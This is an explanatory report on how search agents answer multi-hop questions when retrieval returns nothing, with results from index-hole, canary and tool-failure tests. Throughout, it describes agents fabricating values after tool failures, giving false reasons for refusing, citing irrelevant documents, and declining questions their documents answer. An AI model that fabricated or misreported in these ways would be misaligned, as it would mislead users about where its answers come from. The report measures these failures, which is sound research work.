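# Answering multi-hop questions from memory when retrieval returns nothing: how often language-model agents do it and how to detect it

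## What is an unsupported sub-answer?

An unsupported sub-answer is an answer to one step of a multi-hop question that a search agent gives without any retrieved text to support it. A multi-hop question takes two or more facts to answer, each needed to find the next. A search agent, the usual software for answering such questions, is a language model that calls a search tool, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. When a search returns nothing useful, the agent can still fill in that step. The model may have learned the fact in training, and if it didn't, it can still write something plausible. The sub-answer may be right or wrong, and in the final reply it can look exactly like one the agent looked up.

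### Hops, searches and memory

A hop is one step of a multi-hop question, made up of a sub-question and its sub-answer. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) give an example in *HotpotQA*, a collection of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles: "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Hop 1 finds Thom Yorke and hop 2 finds his date of birth. They call Thom Yorke the bridge entity, meaning the result of the first hop that the second hop needs. The workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, so the collection records which text should support it.

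*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Trivedi and colleagues wanted every hop to depend on the one before it, which was not the case in many earlier questions. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, a model can give the title without working out who the author is. Trivedi and colleagues reason that a model that gets each hop right with probability $p$ gets all $k$ hops right with probability at most $p^k$. A model that jumps to the last hop succeeds with some probability $r$, which does not shrink as the chain grows,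 so a good multi-hop question keeps $r$ below $p^k$. This matters for any experiment that removes evidence, because a model that can skip a hop does not need the text for it.

The agent works through the hops in a loop. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation until it gives an answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to search, uses a version of this loop. The model writes some reasoning, then a query between two markers. The surrounding program stops the model there, runs the query, pastes the retrieved passages into the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches its action limit. The model is prompted to answer once it finds "no further external knowledge needed". Only the model judges when that is the case, and no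 step in the loop compares the answer with the passages.

The agent searches an index, a store of short passages prepared for fast lookup. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, and many later experiments use an index of the same size. The search tool scores passages against the query and returns the "top k", the k passages with the best scores, where k is typically between three and ten. A keyword method such as BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query. The newer method, dense retrieval, turns the query and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's (*With Argus Eyes*, 2026).

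Lewis and colleagues called the document index non-parametric memory and the agent's other source, the model's trained weights, parametric memory. In this report, parametric memory means what a model can recall from training without seeing a document. A closed-book answer is one that a model gives with no documents and no search. Lewis and colleagues noted that knowledge in the weights is hard to correct or extend, and that it is hard to tell where a given answer came from. An index avoids both problems because an editor can replace a passage and a reader can read it.

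### A worked example

In this example with invented names, a user asks where the architect of the Ostrey town library studied. The agent first searches for the library's designer and retrieves a page of local history with the sentence "Hanna Kvitt drew the plans for the library in 1926." This passage supports the agent's answer to hop 1. For hop 2, the agent searches for "Hanna Kvitt architect education" and retrieves five passages. One is about a library in a neighbouring town, one is about a footballer called Kvitt, and three are about the history of architectural training. None of them has any information on where Hanna Kvitt studied.

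The agent can now abstain by answering "unknown" or by reporting that the evidence does not settle the question. An abstention can still include the answer to the first hop. "Hanna Kvitt designed the library, but the search did not find where she studied" is more useful to the reader than "unknown".

The agent can search again, either by rewording the query or by retrieving more passages. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It writes the chain of hops as a small computer program and stores each sub-answer as a variable for the next query to use. If a sub-answer comes back as "unknown", the system repeats the step with ten passages instead of five. Searching again helps when the first query missed a fact that the index contains, but if the index lacks the fact, the agent faces the same choice again.

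The model can also recall an answer. For example, if a biographical dictionary in the training data placed Kvitt at the Delmouth School of Architecture, the model might reproduce that. Finally, it can invent an answer. If the training data contained nothing about Kvitt's schooling, but many architects of her generation went to technical colleges, the model might write "Norrhaven Technical College".

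An unsupported sub-answer may be recalled from memory or invented. Both look the same in the text, for example a confident sentence naming a school. Checking whether the answer is correct does not reliably distinguish them either, since a recalled fact may be wrong and an invented one may happen to be right.

### Support is separate from correctness

A sub-answer is supported if it follows from text that a tool returned, which may be spread over several passages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a paper on citation mistakes in research agents, lets its judging model combine documents and counts a statement as supported only if the documents together cover every factual claim in it. Text can be on the right topic and still not support an answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, give the example of a notice about a change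 of room. The notice supports an answer if it gives the new room, but not if it confirms only that the move took place. In that second case, repeating the old room is unsupported.

Whether a sub-answer has support and whether it is true are two questions, and all four combinations occur. Suppose that Kvitt in fact studied at Delmouth:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A retrieved biography places Kvitt at Delmouth, and the agent repeats it. | A retrieved biography places her at Norrhaven by mistake, and the agent repeats it. |
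| Unsupported | No retrieved passage covers her schooling. The agent writes "Delmouth". | No retrieved passage covers her schooling. The agent writes "Norrhaven". |

In the lower left cell, the user has the correct answer but can't tell that it belongs there rather than in the lower right cell, where the answers are false. A reader who opens the agent's sources finds material on a footballer and the history of education, and has to redo the research. An answer in the upper right cell is false but easier to check, because the reader can find the biography, see who wrote it and compare it with another.

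An unsupported sub-answer is worse when the agent attaches a citation to it. An answer can be correct even if its citations don't support it, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from factual error. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from memory, and then looks for a document to cite. It may pick one about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin". The reader then trusts a correct answer because of an irrelevant document. This is harmless for Berlin, but Wallat and colleagues worry that it produces misplaced trust on medical or legal questions, where the reader may be unable to check the claim directly.

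Citation faithfulness is a stricter standard than support. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that says so, the citation is unfaithful because the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. Under the definition used here, the answer is still supported because the reader can check it against the document.

The position of the unsupported step in a chain also matters. If the agent had guessed the architect at hop 1, it might have found an excellent biography of the wrong person at hop 2. That biography would support every sentence about her education, but nothing retrieved would show that she was the architect, so the reply would still be unsupported.

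### The forms that "nothing" takes

The Kvitt search failed by returning five useless passages. It could have failed in other ways:

| Form | What the agent might receive at hop 2 |
|---|---|
| An error | A status of "error" with a server code, or a timeout |
| An empty list | A status of "ok" and a list with no results in it |
| Irrelevant passages | Five passages about a footballer, another library and architectural training |
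| A damaged or partial result | A biography of Kvitt that breaks off before her student years, or one with the name of the school blacked out |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) divides these failures into signalled ones, which the tool reports as errors, and unsignalled ones, which it returns as if the call had succeeded. The form of the failure changes what agents do next. Server errors and timeouts are signalled. Corrupted, redacted, truncated, outdated and empty results are unsignalled, as are results that lack the needed field. An empty list is a borderline case because a person can see that it contains nothing, but its status is still "ok", so the agent has to work out for itself that the search failed.

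The tools in Sethi and colleagues' study look up private records rather than documents, which makes the failure easy to see. For example, an agent asks for a bank account balance and receives the value "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok". If it replies that the balance is $4,182.30, it is fabricating, which means stating as fact a value that the tool did not return. Sethi and colleagues also call it fabrication when an agent reports "#Zx!!" as the balance. All the accounts are fictional, so a model cannot have learned the true balance in training. A model may recall the answer to a question about the public world, however, so this report uses the broader term "unsupported".

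When a search tool fails, it usually returns irrelevant passages and rarely an empty list, because it ranks passages and some passage always ranks first. In its documentation for Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, Elastic describes vector search as finding the k nearest vectors to the query. Some vectors are always nearest, however far away they are. In the same documentation, Elastic treats a search with no results as a fault to troubleshoot. A plain keyword search returns nothing only if no passage shares a usable word with the query, which hardly ever happens among 21 million passages. An operator can set a minimum score below which the tool returns nothing, but a poorly chosen minimum discards good passages along with bad ones.

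Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, add that engineers tune the parts of a commercial search system to rank results well, not to detect when the search has missed. The agent therefore receives a miss in the same format as a hit. If it gets five useless passages, it also can't tell whether the index lacks the fact or the search failed to find it. *With Argus Eyes* is about the second case.

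### The evidence-only rule and its alternative

Many designers of search agents want them to follow an evidence-only rule, which requires the agent to answer only from what it retrieved. Li and colleagues state the rule formally. Let $s = 1$ if the retrieved text contains sufficient correct support for the answer $g$, and $s = 0$ if it does not. The right action is to give $g$ when $s = 1$ and to reply "Insufficient information." when $s = 0$, even if the model could recall $g$ from memory.

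Under the rule, Li and colleagues let the agent use parametric memory to interpret a passage, since reading takes background knowledge. If a retrieved page reads "Kvitt took her diploma at Delmouth in 1919", the agent may use what it learned in training about diplomas to conclude that she studied there, but it may not supply the name Delmouth from memory.

Alternatively, the agent can use memory as long as it says so. At hop 2 it would write: "The search found nothing on Kvitt's training. From memory, and unchecked, she studied at Delmouth." The sub-answer is still unsupported, but the reader is told that it is. One early method from Yao and colleagues combined search and memory. If the search loop produced no answer within a fixed number of steps (seven for HotpotQA), the system had the model reason without search, sampled 21 answers and took the most common. Whether such a fallback is acceptable,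 and for which questions, is disputed.

### How experimenters score answers

The most common score in this field is exact match. A program gives the agent's final answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This is quick to compute and needs no human judge, and Jin and colleagues use it both to reward Search-R1 during training and to test it afterwards. But exact match can reject right answers. If the reference answer is "Delmouth School of Architecture", an agent that answers "Delmouth" scores 0. Yao and colleagues created a separate failure category for right answers that did not exactly match the label. A looser variant, cover exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference string, so a full sentence with the school's name in it passes, but "Delmouth" alone still fails.

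Neither version measures whether a sub-answer is supported. An agent that recalls the school's full name scores as well as one that found it in a biography, and an agent that abstains scores 0, the same as one that writes "Norrhaven". To test for support, experimenters have to control what the index contains. Chandradevan and colleagues use index holes, which are questions whose answer-bearing passages they have deleted from the search index, so that a right answer can only come from memory. Under the evidence-only rule, the agent should abstain on these questions. They also run every question with its passages left in place, because an agent that always replied "unknown" would score perfectly on the index holes. A refusal or abstention on a question that the documents answer is a false refusal.

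## What do search agents do when the index does not hold the answer, and how often?

Some search agents answer almost every question whose evidence is missing, and others decline most of them. In the test with the strictest controls, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined at most 2% of these questions. In two other experiments, agents built on different models declined between 66% and 92%. The choice of model explains part of this gap, and the agent's instructions and surrounding software seem to explain much of the rest.

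### How the index-hole test works

To tell whether an agent recalled an answer or read it, Chandradevan and colleagues run each question once with the full index and once as an index hole. The index holds 21 million Wikipedia passages, which the search tool ranks with BM25. The questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, most of which need one hop, and from HotpotQA, where they used only the questions with a bridge entity, which need two. Both collections name the Wikipedia articles that contain the answer, called the gold articles.

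Deleting an answer from Wikipedia is harder than it sounds, because articles repeat one another. If the biography of Hanna Kvitt disappeared, the article on the Delmouth School might still list her as a graduate. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore put the questions through six filters, in this order:

| Filter | Purpose | Natural Questions left | HotpotQA left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting pool) | | 2,837 | 5,918 |
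| Drop yes/no answers, numbers, years, and very short or long answers | A matching program would misjudge them | 2,402 | 5,166 |
| Every gold article is in the index | The deletion can cover all of them | 2,063 | 4,211 |
| A gold passage contains the answer | Deleting the gold articles removes it | 1,989 | 4,035 |
| At most 2,000 passages contain the answer | The deletion spares the rest of the index | 1,281 | 2,935 |
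| A search for the question finds the answer in the top 20 passages | The question is answerable before the deletion | 748 | 1,634 |
| After the deletion, none of the top 50 passages contains the answer | The hole is real | 257 | 783 |

They used all 257 Natural Questions and, to save on API costs, a sample of 300 from HotpotQA.

In a hole run, a filter inside the tool drops every passage from the gold articles, about 30 per question, plus any other passage that contains the answer. The tool then refills the list to its usual five passages (three for Search-R1), so the agent can't infer a deletion from a short list. Chandradevan and colleagues later scanned all 266,969 passages the agents saw in hole runs and found no accepted answer in any.

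The prompt tells the agent to answer "using the search tool", allows up to eight searches, and tells it to reply "unknown" if it cannot answer. It does not tell the agent to ignore what it remembers. An agent that answers from memory therefore breaks the evidence-only rule without disobeying its instructions. After the eighth search, the program prompts the agent for a final answer. A run can end in a right answer (by cover exact match), a wrong answer, an abstention, or no answer.

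### Results with the ordinary search tool

The table gives percentages for Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second. The last column comes from the runs with the full index. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are open models from Alibaba with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The Claude models range from small (Haiku) to large (Opus).

| Agent | Abstains in a hole | Wrong in a hole | Right from memory in a hole | Right with the full index |
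|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 / 12.3 | 79.0 / 84.3 | 4.3 / 3.3 | 31.5 / 28.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 / 41.3 | 69.6 / 55.0 | 5.8 / 3.3 | 35.8 / 32.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 / 40.7 | 50.6 / 48.7 | 14.8 / 9.3 | 43.6 / 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 35.0 / 47.7 | 35.0 / 28.3 | 46.7 / 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 52.9 / 49.7 | 41.6 / 41.3 | 54.1 / 58.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 94.2 / 97.0 | 5.1 / 3.0 | 38.5 / 40.3 |

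Opus 5.5 almost never abstains, and it answers about 41% of the questions correctly from memory in both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Deleting all the evidence lowers its score by only 12.5 points on Natural Questions and 17 on HotpotQA, whereas Qwen3-8B loses most of its correct answers. An ordinary accuracy test is therefore weak evidence of whether Opus 5.5 has read anything. Its memory is still a poor substitute for the index, since fewer than half of the answers it gave when the evidence was missing were right.

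Stronger models do not abstain more in this test. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B abstain on about 41% of the HotpotQA questions, while the two strongest models abstain on about 2%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstains on 4.7% and 9.0%, more than its successor. Search-R1, which was trained on an exact-match reward, never abstains.

Some rows add up to less than 100% because some runs end with no answer. By subtraction, about 29% of Sonnet 5.5's Natural Questions runs ended this way, which partly explains its comparatively low wrong rate there.

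Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copy a span of text from an irrelevant passage that the tool returned, rather than coming from memory. In the Kvitt example, the passage about the neighbouring town's library might say that its architect trained at Norrhaven, and the agent would report that Kvitt trained there. This misreading needs a different remedy from recall, because the agent can cite a passage for its answer. The rate probably differs widely between Search-R1, which is nearly always wrong, and Opus 5.5, which can answer many of the questions from memory.

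Chandradevan and colleagues also ran the ordinary tool with one more sentence in the prompt, telling the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results held no evidence for an answer. Abstention by Opus 5.5 rose to 21.4% on Natural Questions and 20.0% on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, its right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers barely moved, from 52.9% to 50.6%. The instruction mostly suppressed answers that were true. One possible reason is that a model that has misread a passage takes its answer to be supported, so the instruction doesn't apply to it. (An explicit refusal from the tool, which they also tested, had little effect on Opus 5.5.)

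Several things limit what these rates mean:

- String matching marks some right answers as wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues had a language model audit the labels. The abstention labels held up, but the wrong rates are upper bounds, and the rates of right answers from memory are correspondingly too low.
- A HotpotQA hole removes the gold articles for both hops. The agent in the Kvitt example found the architect and then got stuck, and this test has no such case.
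- The filters kept only 9% of the Natural Questions pool and 13% of the HotpotQA pool. The surviving answers appear in relatively few places on Wikipedia. Models may have seen them less often in training, in which case they would recall more on ordinary questions.

### Why closed-book scores belong next to these results

An agent that gets only 5% of questions right when the index lacks the answers may be able to recall very few of them, or it may be able to recall many and abstain. A closed-book score on the same questions helps to tell which. If the model also scores 5% closed-book, it had almost nothing to recall. If it scores 40% closed-book but abstains on most of the questions when searching, it is withholding answers it could recall, as the evidence-only rule requires. If it scores 40% closed-book but gets most of them wrong when searching, the irrelevant passages have probably displaced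 answers it could otherwise recall. Chandradevan and colleagues report no closed-book scores beside their results. This matters little for Opus 5.5, which plainly answers from memory, but it leaves unclear how much Haiku 4.5 could have recalled when it abstained.

Closed-book scores also show how much of an ordinary benchmark result could be memory. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) studied a system in which one model plans the searches, a second carries them out and a third writes the answer. They wanted the third model to rely on the evidence it was given, so they tested two candidates without retrieval on 3,869 questions from five collections, most of them multi-hop. DeepSeek got 36.65% right by exact match and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%, so they chose Qwen3-32B.

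The same paper reports scores for single agents that search for themselves. Qwen3-32B reached 31.38%, well above its closed-book score, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 37.24%. Cai and colleagues call the closed-book model just "DeepSeek", so it may be a different version. If it is the same one, searching raised its score by less than a point, so its score with search is almost no evidence that it read what it found. It may still have read the answers to questions it already knew.

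Before this check, Cai and colleagues had dropped 256 of the original 4,125 questions because the planning model answered them without searching. Of these, 182 came from PopQA, a collection of single-hop questions about entities. The 36.65% remained afterwards. Discarding the runs without a search therefore removes only the most visible use of memory, because an agent can also run a search, find nothing and answer from memory.

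Cai and colleagues read DeepSeek's score as a sign of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents discover answers or only confirm what they know, argues that a model can also score well closed-book because its broad knowledge of the world lets it answer questions it has never seen. This seems right for HotpotQA, whose facts all come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. Under either explanation, a right answer is weak evidence that the agent's search worked.

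Models can answer many questions without searching, even on benchmarks designed to require long searches. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with no tools. Across six models and four benchmarks, scores without tools averaged 38.9%. The test raises these scores by prompting models to make their best guess when uncertain and by counting a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.

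### Other agents with the evidence removed

*LiveBrowseComp* also removed evidence from an index. It used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library, in which each document is labeled by whether it helps to answer the question. It removed every helpful document and left the irrelevant ones, including some that look relevant. It then ran six models as search agents and compared them with the same models closed-book.

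All six did worse with the search tool than without it. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search, again counting the best of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5, the best of the six closed-book, got 8.0% right with the search tool. Kimi-K2.6 got 2.3%, less than a tenth of its closed-book score. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop as useless results leading the agents to abandon right answers they already had. It argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when search finds no support for it.

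Another possible explanation is that some of the missing right answers are abstentions, as the evidence-only rule requires. The closed-book prompt tells the model to guess, while the default prompt for the search agents tells them to "avoid unsupported speculation". The published numbers can't rule out this explanation because *LiveBrowseComp* reports only right answers, so an agent that declined gets the same score as one that followed a false lead.

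The study also has evidence on how agents use memory before they answer. The researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model they traced, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document. Chandradevan and colleagues saw a related pattern in the Claude models, which often searched for the answer they already suspected, so the filter had to remove extra passages more often for them. Searching this way is a reasonable check on a guess, but when the index doesn't hold the answer, the search finds nothing and the agent still has its guess.

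Zeng, Deng and colleagues got a very different result with Qwen3.5-Plus, another Alibaba model. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three multi-hop collections and let the agent search up to eight times with a tool that combines keyword and dense retrieval. They also report closed-book scores, on 1,000 questions from each collection. A language model judged whether the answers were right. All figures are percentages:

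| Collection | Right closed-book | Right with evidence removed | Wrong with evidence removed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 59.7 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 66.0 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 72.8 |

Qwen3.5-Plus can answer about 60% of HotpotQA questions from memory in the closed-book test. When the evidence was removed, it answered only 18% correctly and declined most of the others, so it withheld many answers it could have given from memory. Some of the 18% may not have come from memory, because Zeng and colleagues describe no check that the remaining passages lacked the answer.

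It is hard to say why this agent declines so much more than Opus 5.5, because the model, the tool and the questions all differ. The prompt may matter most. Zeng and colleagues publish a summary of how they described the search tool to the agent, but not the agent's full instructions, so readers can't tell whether it was told to refuse.

*MuninAI* (2026) gives better evidence that the software around a model can change the outcome. It describes a research assistant that answers questions from a group's own collection of scientific papers. When the assistant consults a paper, a separate reading component must quote the exact sentence that supports the answer or return the label "not found". The main model receives that label and then either answers or declines. The researchers ran 50 questions that each depend on a single paper, first with the papers in the collection and then with them removed,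 and blocked web access both times.

With the papers removed, the assistant declined 86% of the questions when it ran on Qwen3.6-35B, 92% on Qwen3.8-27B and 80% on gpt-oss-20b. Each version answered 4% correctly. On the larger set that these questions come from, the same three models scored between 34% and 41% without any documents, so they could answer many such questions from memory but mostly didn't.

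The same caution led the assistant to decline 30% to 42% of the questions even when the papers were available. The test is small, and its questions are not multi-hop, so an agent that has to carry an answer from one step to the next might behave differently.

A simpler setup in the same study produced many refusals even without a "not found" label. The researchers pasted five retrieved documents into the prompt once and asked for an answer. Qwen3.6-35B declined 22.6% of the questions when it saw no documents and 74.9% when it saw the five, while its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 12.6%. *MuninAI* attributes the fall in accuracy to searches that missed the right paper, which led the model to decline because the documents didn't contain the fact. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model abstain as well as mislead it.

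### Knowledge-gap canaries in commercial products

Companies sell services that answer questions from a customer's own documents, and usually promise that the answers will come from those documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of these services with "knowledge-gap canaries", which are questions whose answers are known to be missing from the document collection. If a service answers one, even correctly, it has used something other than the documents.

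They found their canaries by accident. They had collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded the same pages into all three products. A check then showed that for 18 questions the collection didn't contain the answer. They kept these as canaries and ran each one three times, which gave 54 trials per product:

| Product | Underlying model | Canary trials answered | Of those, right |
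|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini File Search | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| OpenAI file search | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

The Google and OpenAI products had the same instructions to rely on the documents, including a phrase for declining. The Google product still answered nearly every canary. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept an instruction to decline with each request, so its product had none, but it answered the fewest.

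CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, who disclose this and have published their logs. Their data support the contrast between Google's product and the other two, but not a ranking of those two, which answered four and three of the 18 questions. All of the questions are short requests for a single fact, so none is multi-hop.

CustomGPT.ai's test and the index-hole test both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model declined to answer at very different rates. In CustomGPT.ai's product, it declined 83% of the canary trials. In the agent that Chandradevan and colleagues built, it declined 4.7% of the holes in Natural Questions and 9.0% in HotpotQA. The canaries may be harder to answer from memory, since they come from a benchmark of obscure facts. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a model's abstention rate depends on the agent built on it, so a rate measured in one agent can't be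 assumed to hold in another.

Canaries also expose a flaw in ordinary scoring. Google's product had the highest accuracy on the full set of questions, 96.8%, partly because it answered nearly everything, canaries included. Do Rosario and colleagues propose a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong one. If a product's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

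$$p - 4(1 - p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. Below that, the product does better to decline. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so a guess can never lower the score. Do Rosario and colleagues also score every answered canary as −4, even a right one. With these rules OpenAI's product moves into first place and Google's into second. CustomGPT.ai's comes last on both measures, because it declined 11.1% of all the questions, most of which the documents could answer.

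### Tests on the live web

Researchers can't remove a fact from the live web, because they can't delete it from other people's pages. When *MuninAI* removed papers, it therefore also cut off the assistant's web access so that the assistant couldn't find the same papers elsewhere.

One way around this is to ask about things that don't exist. *MuninAI* tested its assistant on 100 references to invented papers, with web search on. Eighty were identifiers that matched no real publication, and 20 were descriptions of a title and a finding. The assistant correctly declined all 100 when it ran on Qwen3.8-27B and 98 on Qwen3.6-35B. On gpt-oss-20b it declined at least 72, and 20 of the others ended with an empty message. These results are good, but the task is fairly easy. A false identifier fails as soon as the agent looks it up, but when a fact about a real person is missing, there are still many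 related pages the agent could misread.

Another way is to ask about facts that are too recent for the model to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as the details of a newly disclosed software flaw. Without search, no tested model got more than 2% right. With live web search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who searched for the answers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

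This design is the reverse of an index hole. The evidence is available but the model hasn't memorized it, so a right answer must come largely from reading. The design can't show whether an agent abstains properly, because every question has an answer on the web, and *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't separate failures into wrong answers and abstentions. Models trained after spring 2026 may have learned these facts, so anyone who reuses the questions needs to measure the closed-book scores again.

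## Does it matter whether the tool returns an error, an empty list or irrelevant text?

What the tool returns matters a great deal for most agents. They usually report the failure when they receive a plain error message, but often pass the result on to the user if it resembles an answer. The main exception found so far is that Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, answers most questions about public facts whatever the tool returns.

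### Failures on private records

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 test items about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, including banking, stock control and medical results, so an agent can't answer any of them from memory. Each item pairs a question with one of the eight failures listed earlier, and each failure occurs equally often in every kind of system. The test program forces the agent to call the tool and returns the same useless reply to every call, so retrying can't help.

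The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran with two prompts. The "deployment" prompt includes a sentence telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company's instructions might. The "neutral" prompt leaves that sentence out.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the replies into four groups. In the earlier example, where the tool returns "#Zx!!" in place of a bank balance, they look like this:

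| Label | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the true reason | "The account service sent back something unreadable." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I don't have access to account balances." |
| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "It seems to be #Zx!!, but that may be corrupted." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The balance is $4,182.30" or "The balance is #Zx!!" |

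Sethi and colleagues count both unfaithful refusals and fabrications as "dishonest", although the experiment doesn't measure whether the model intends to mislead. With the deployment prompt, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. The judge found only one hedged answer in 5,111 replies.

These rates cover the 688 items that ask for something the tool is meant to provide. On the other 336, a refusal such as "this tool doesn't hold that" is true, but the judge tended to label it false. The results by type of failure, with 86 items in each row, are percentages of dishonest replies:

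| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted value | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Result without the needed field | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Result cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Sethi and colleagues attribute almost all of this variation to whether the tool signals the failure, but that is only part of the explanation, because the rate ranges from 3.5% to 45.3% among unsignalled failures. They also observe that the rate is highest when some text appears where the answer should be and low when that place is visibly empty.

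The 45.3% includes replies that just repeat the placeholder, such as "The balance is [REDACTED]". These count as fabrications but would mislead few readers, and the published rates don't separate them from invented figures.

The prompt matters too. On three other models, the deployment prompt raised fabrication by 6 to 17 points over the neutral one. Sethi and colleagues also tested the default prompts of three agent-building packages. With CrewAI's prompt, in a slightly different set-up, 24.67% of replies were dishonest. They read the default prompts of nine such packages, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

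This evidence is limited. The tools are stand-ins that return fixed text, and the tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is older than the Gemini 3 Flash used in the canary test. The judge comes from the same model family, and one person checked only 30 of its labels.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a similar gap in six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, while the test program injected at most one fault per run. A judging model, which did not know where the faults were, read what the agent wrote next and labelled whether it treated the result as a problem. By this measure, the agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with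 no injected fault, partly because the tasks themselves produce genuine errors.

### One fault, three replies

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made a closer comparison in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by changing the tool's reply while keeping the task the same. Their agents work with real files, databases and a small local web server, all filled with data made for the test. Each task has a known correct answer that the agent can also reach without the faulty call. The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

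A judging model compared each final answer with the right one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Runs that ended without an answer counted as honest failures. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact, such as a total that it adds up from incomplete data and reports as complete.

For the comparison, they took 27 tasks and made the same tool call fail in three ways. It returned misleading partial data, a valid result with nothing in it, or a denial, which is a message that the data is unavailable. With four agents and three repeats, this gives 324 runs per reply. The figures are percentages:

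| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Agents fabricated answers about twice as often when the tool returned partial data as when it returned a denial. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so with a denial, agents mostly gave correct answers where they would otherwise have fabricated them. Presumably an agent that sees a denial looks for the second route. When the needed information is missing from the index, there is no second route, so a denial can at best turn a wrong answer into an abstention.

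The gap between an empty result and a denial is only 3.8 points, which could easily be chance with this number of runs. Compared with partial data, a denial cut DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate from 25% to zero, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 37% to 33%. A small model can evidently still make something up after reading that the data is unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues also ran a larger test, with nine types of fault and 2,100 runs. Truncated data again produced the most fabrication (38.3%), compared with 15.3% for refused permission and 6.1% for a locked database. They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%.

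### Silent ingestion

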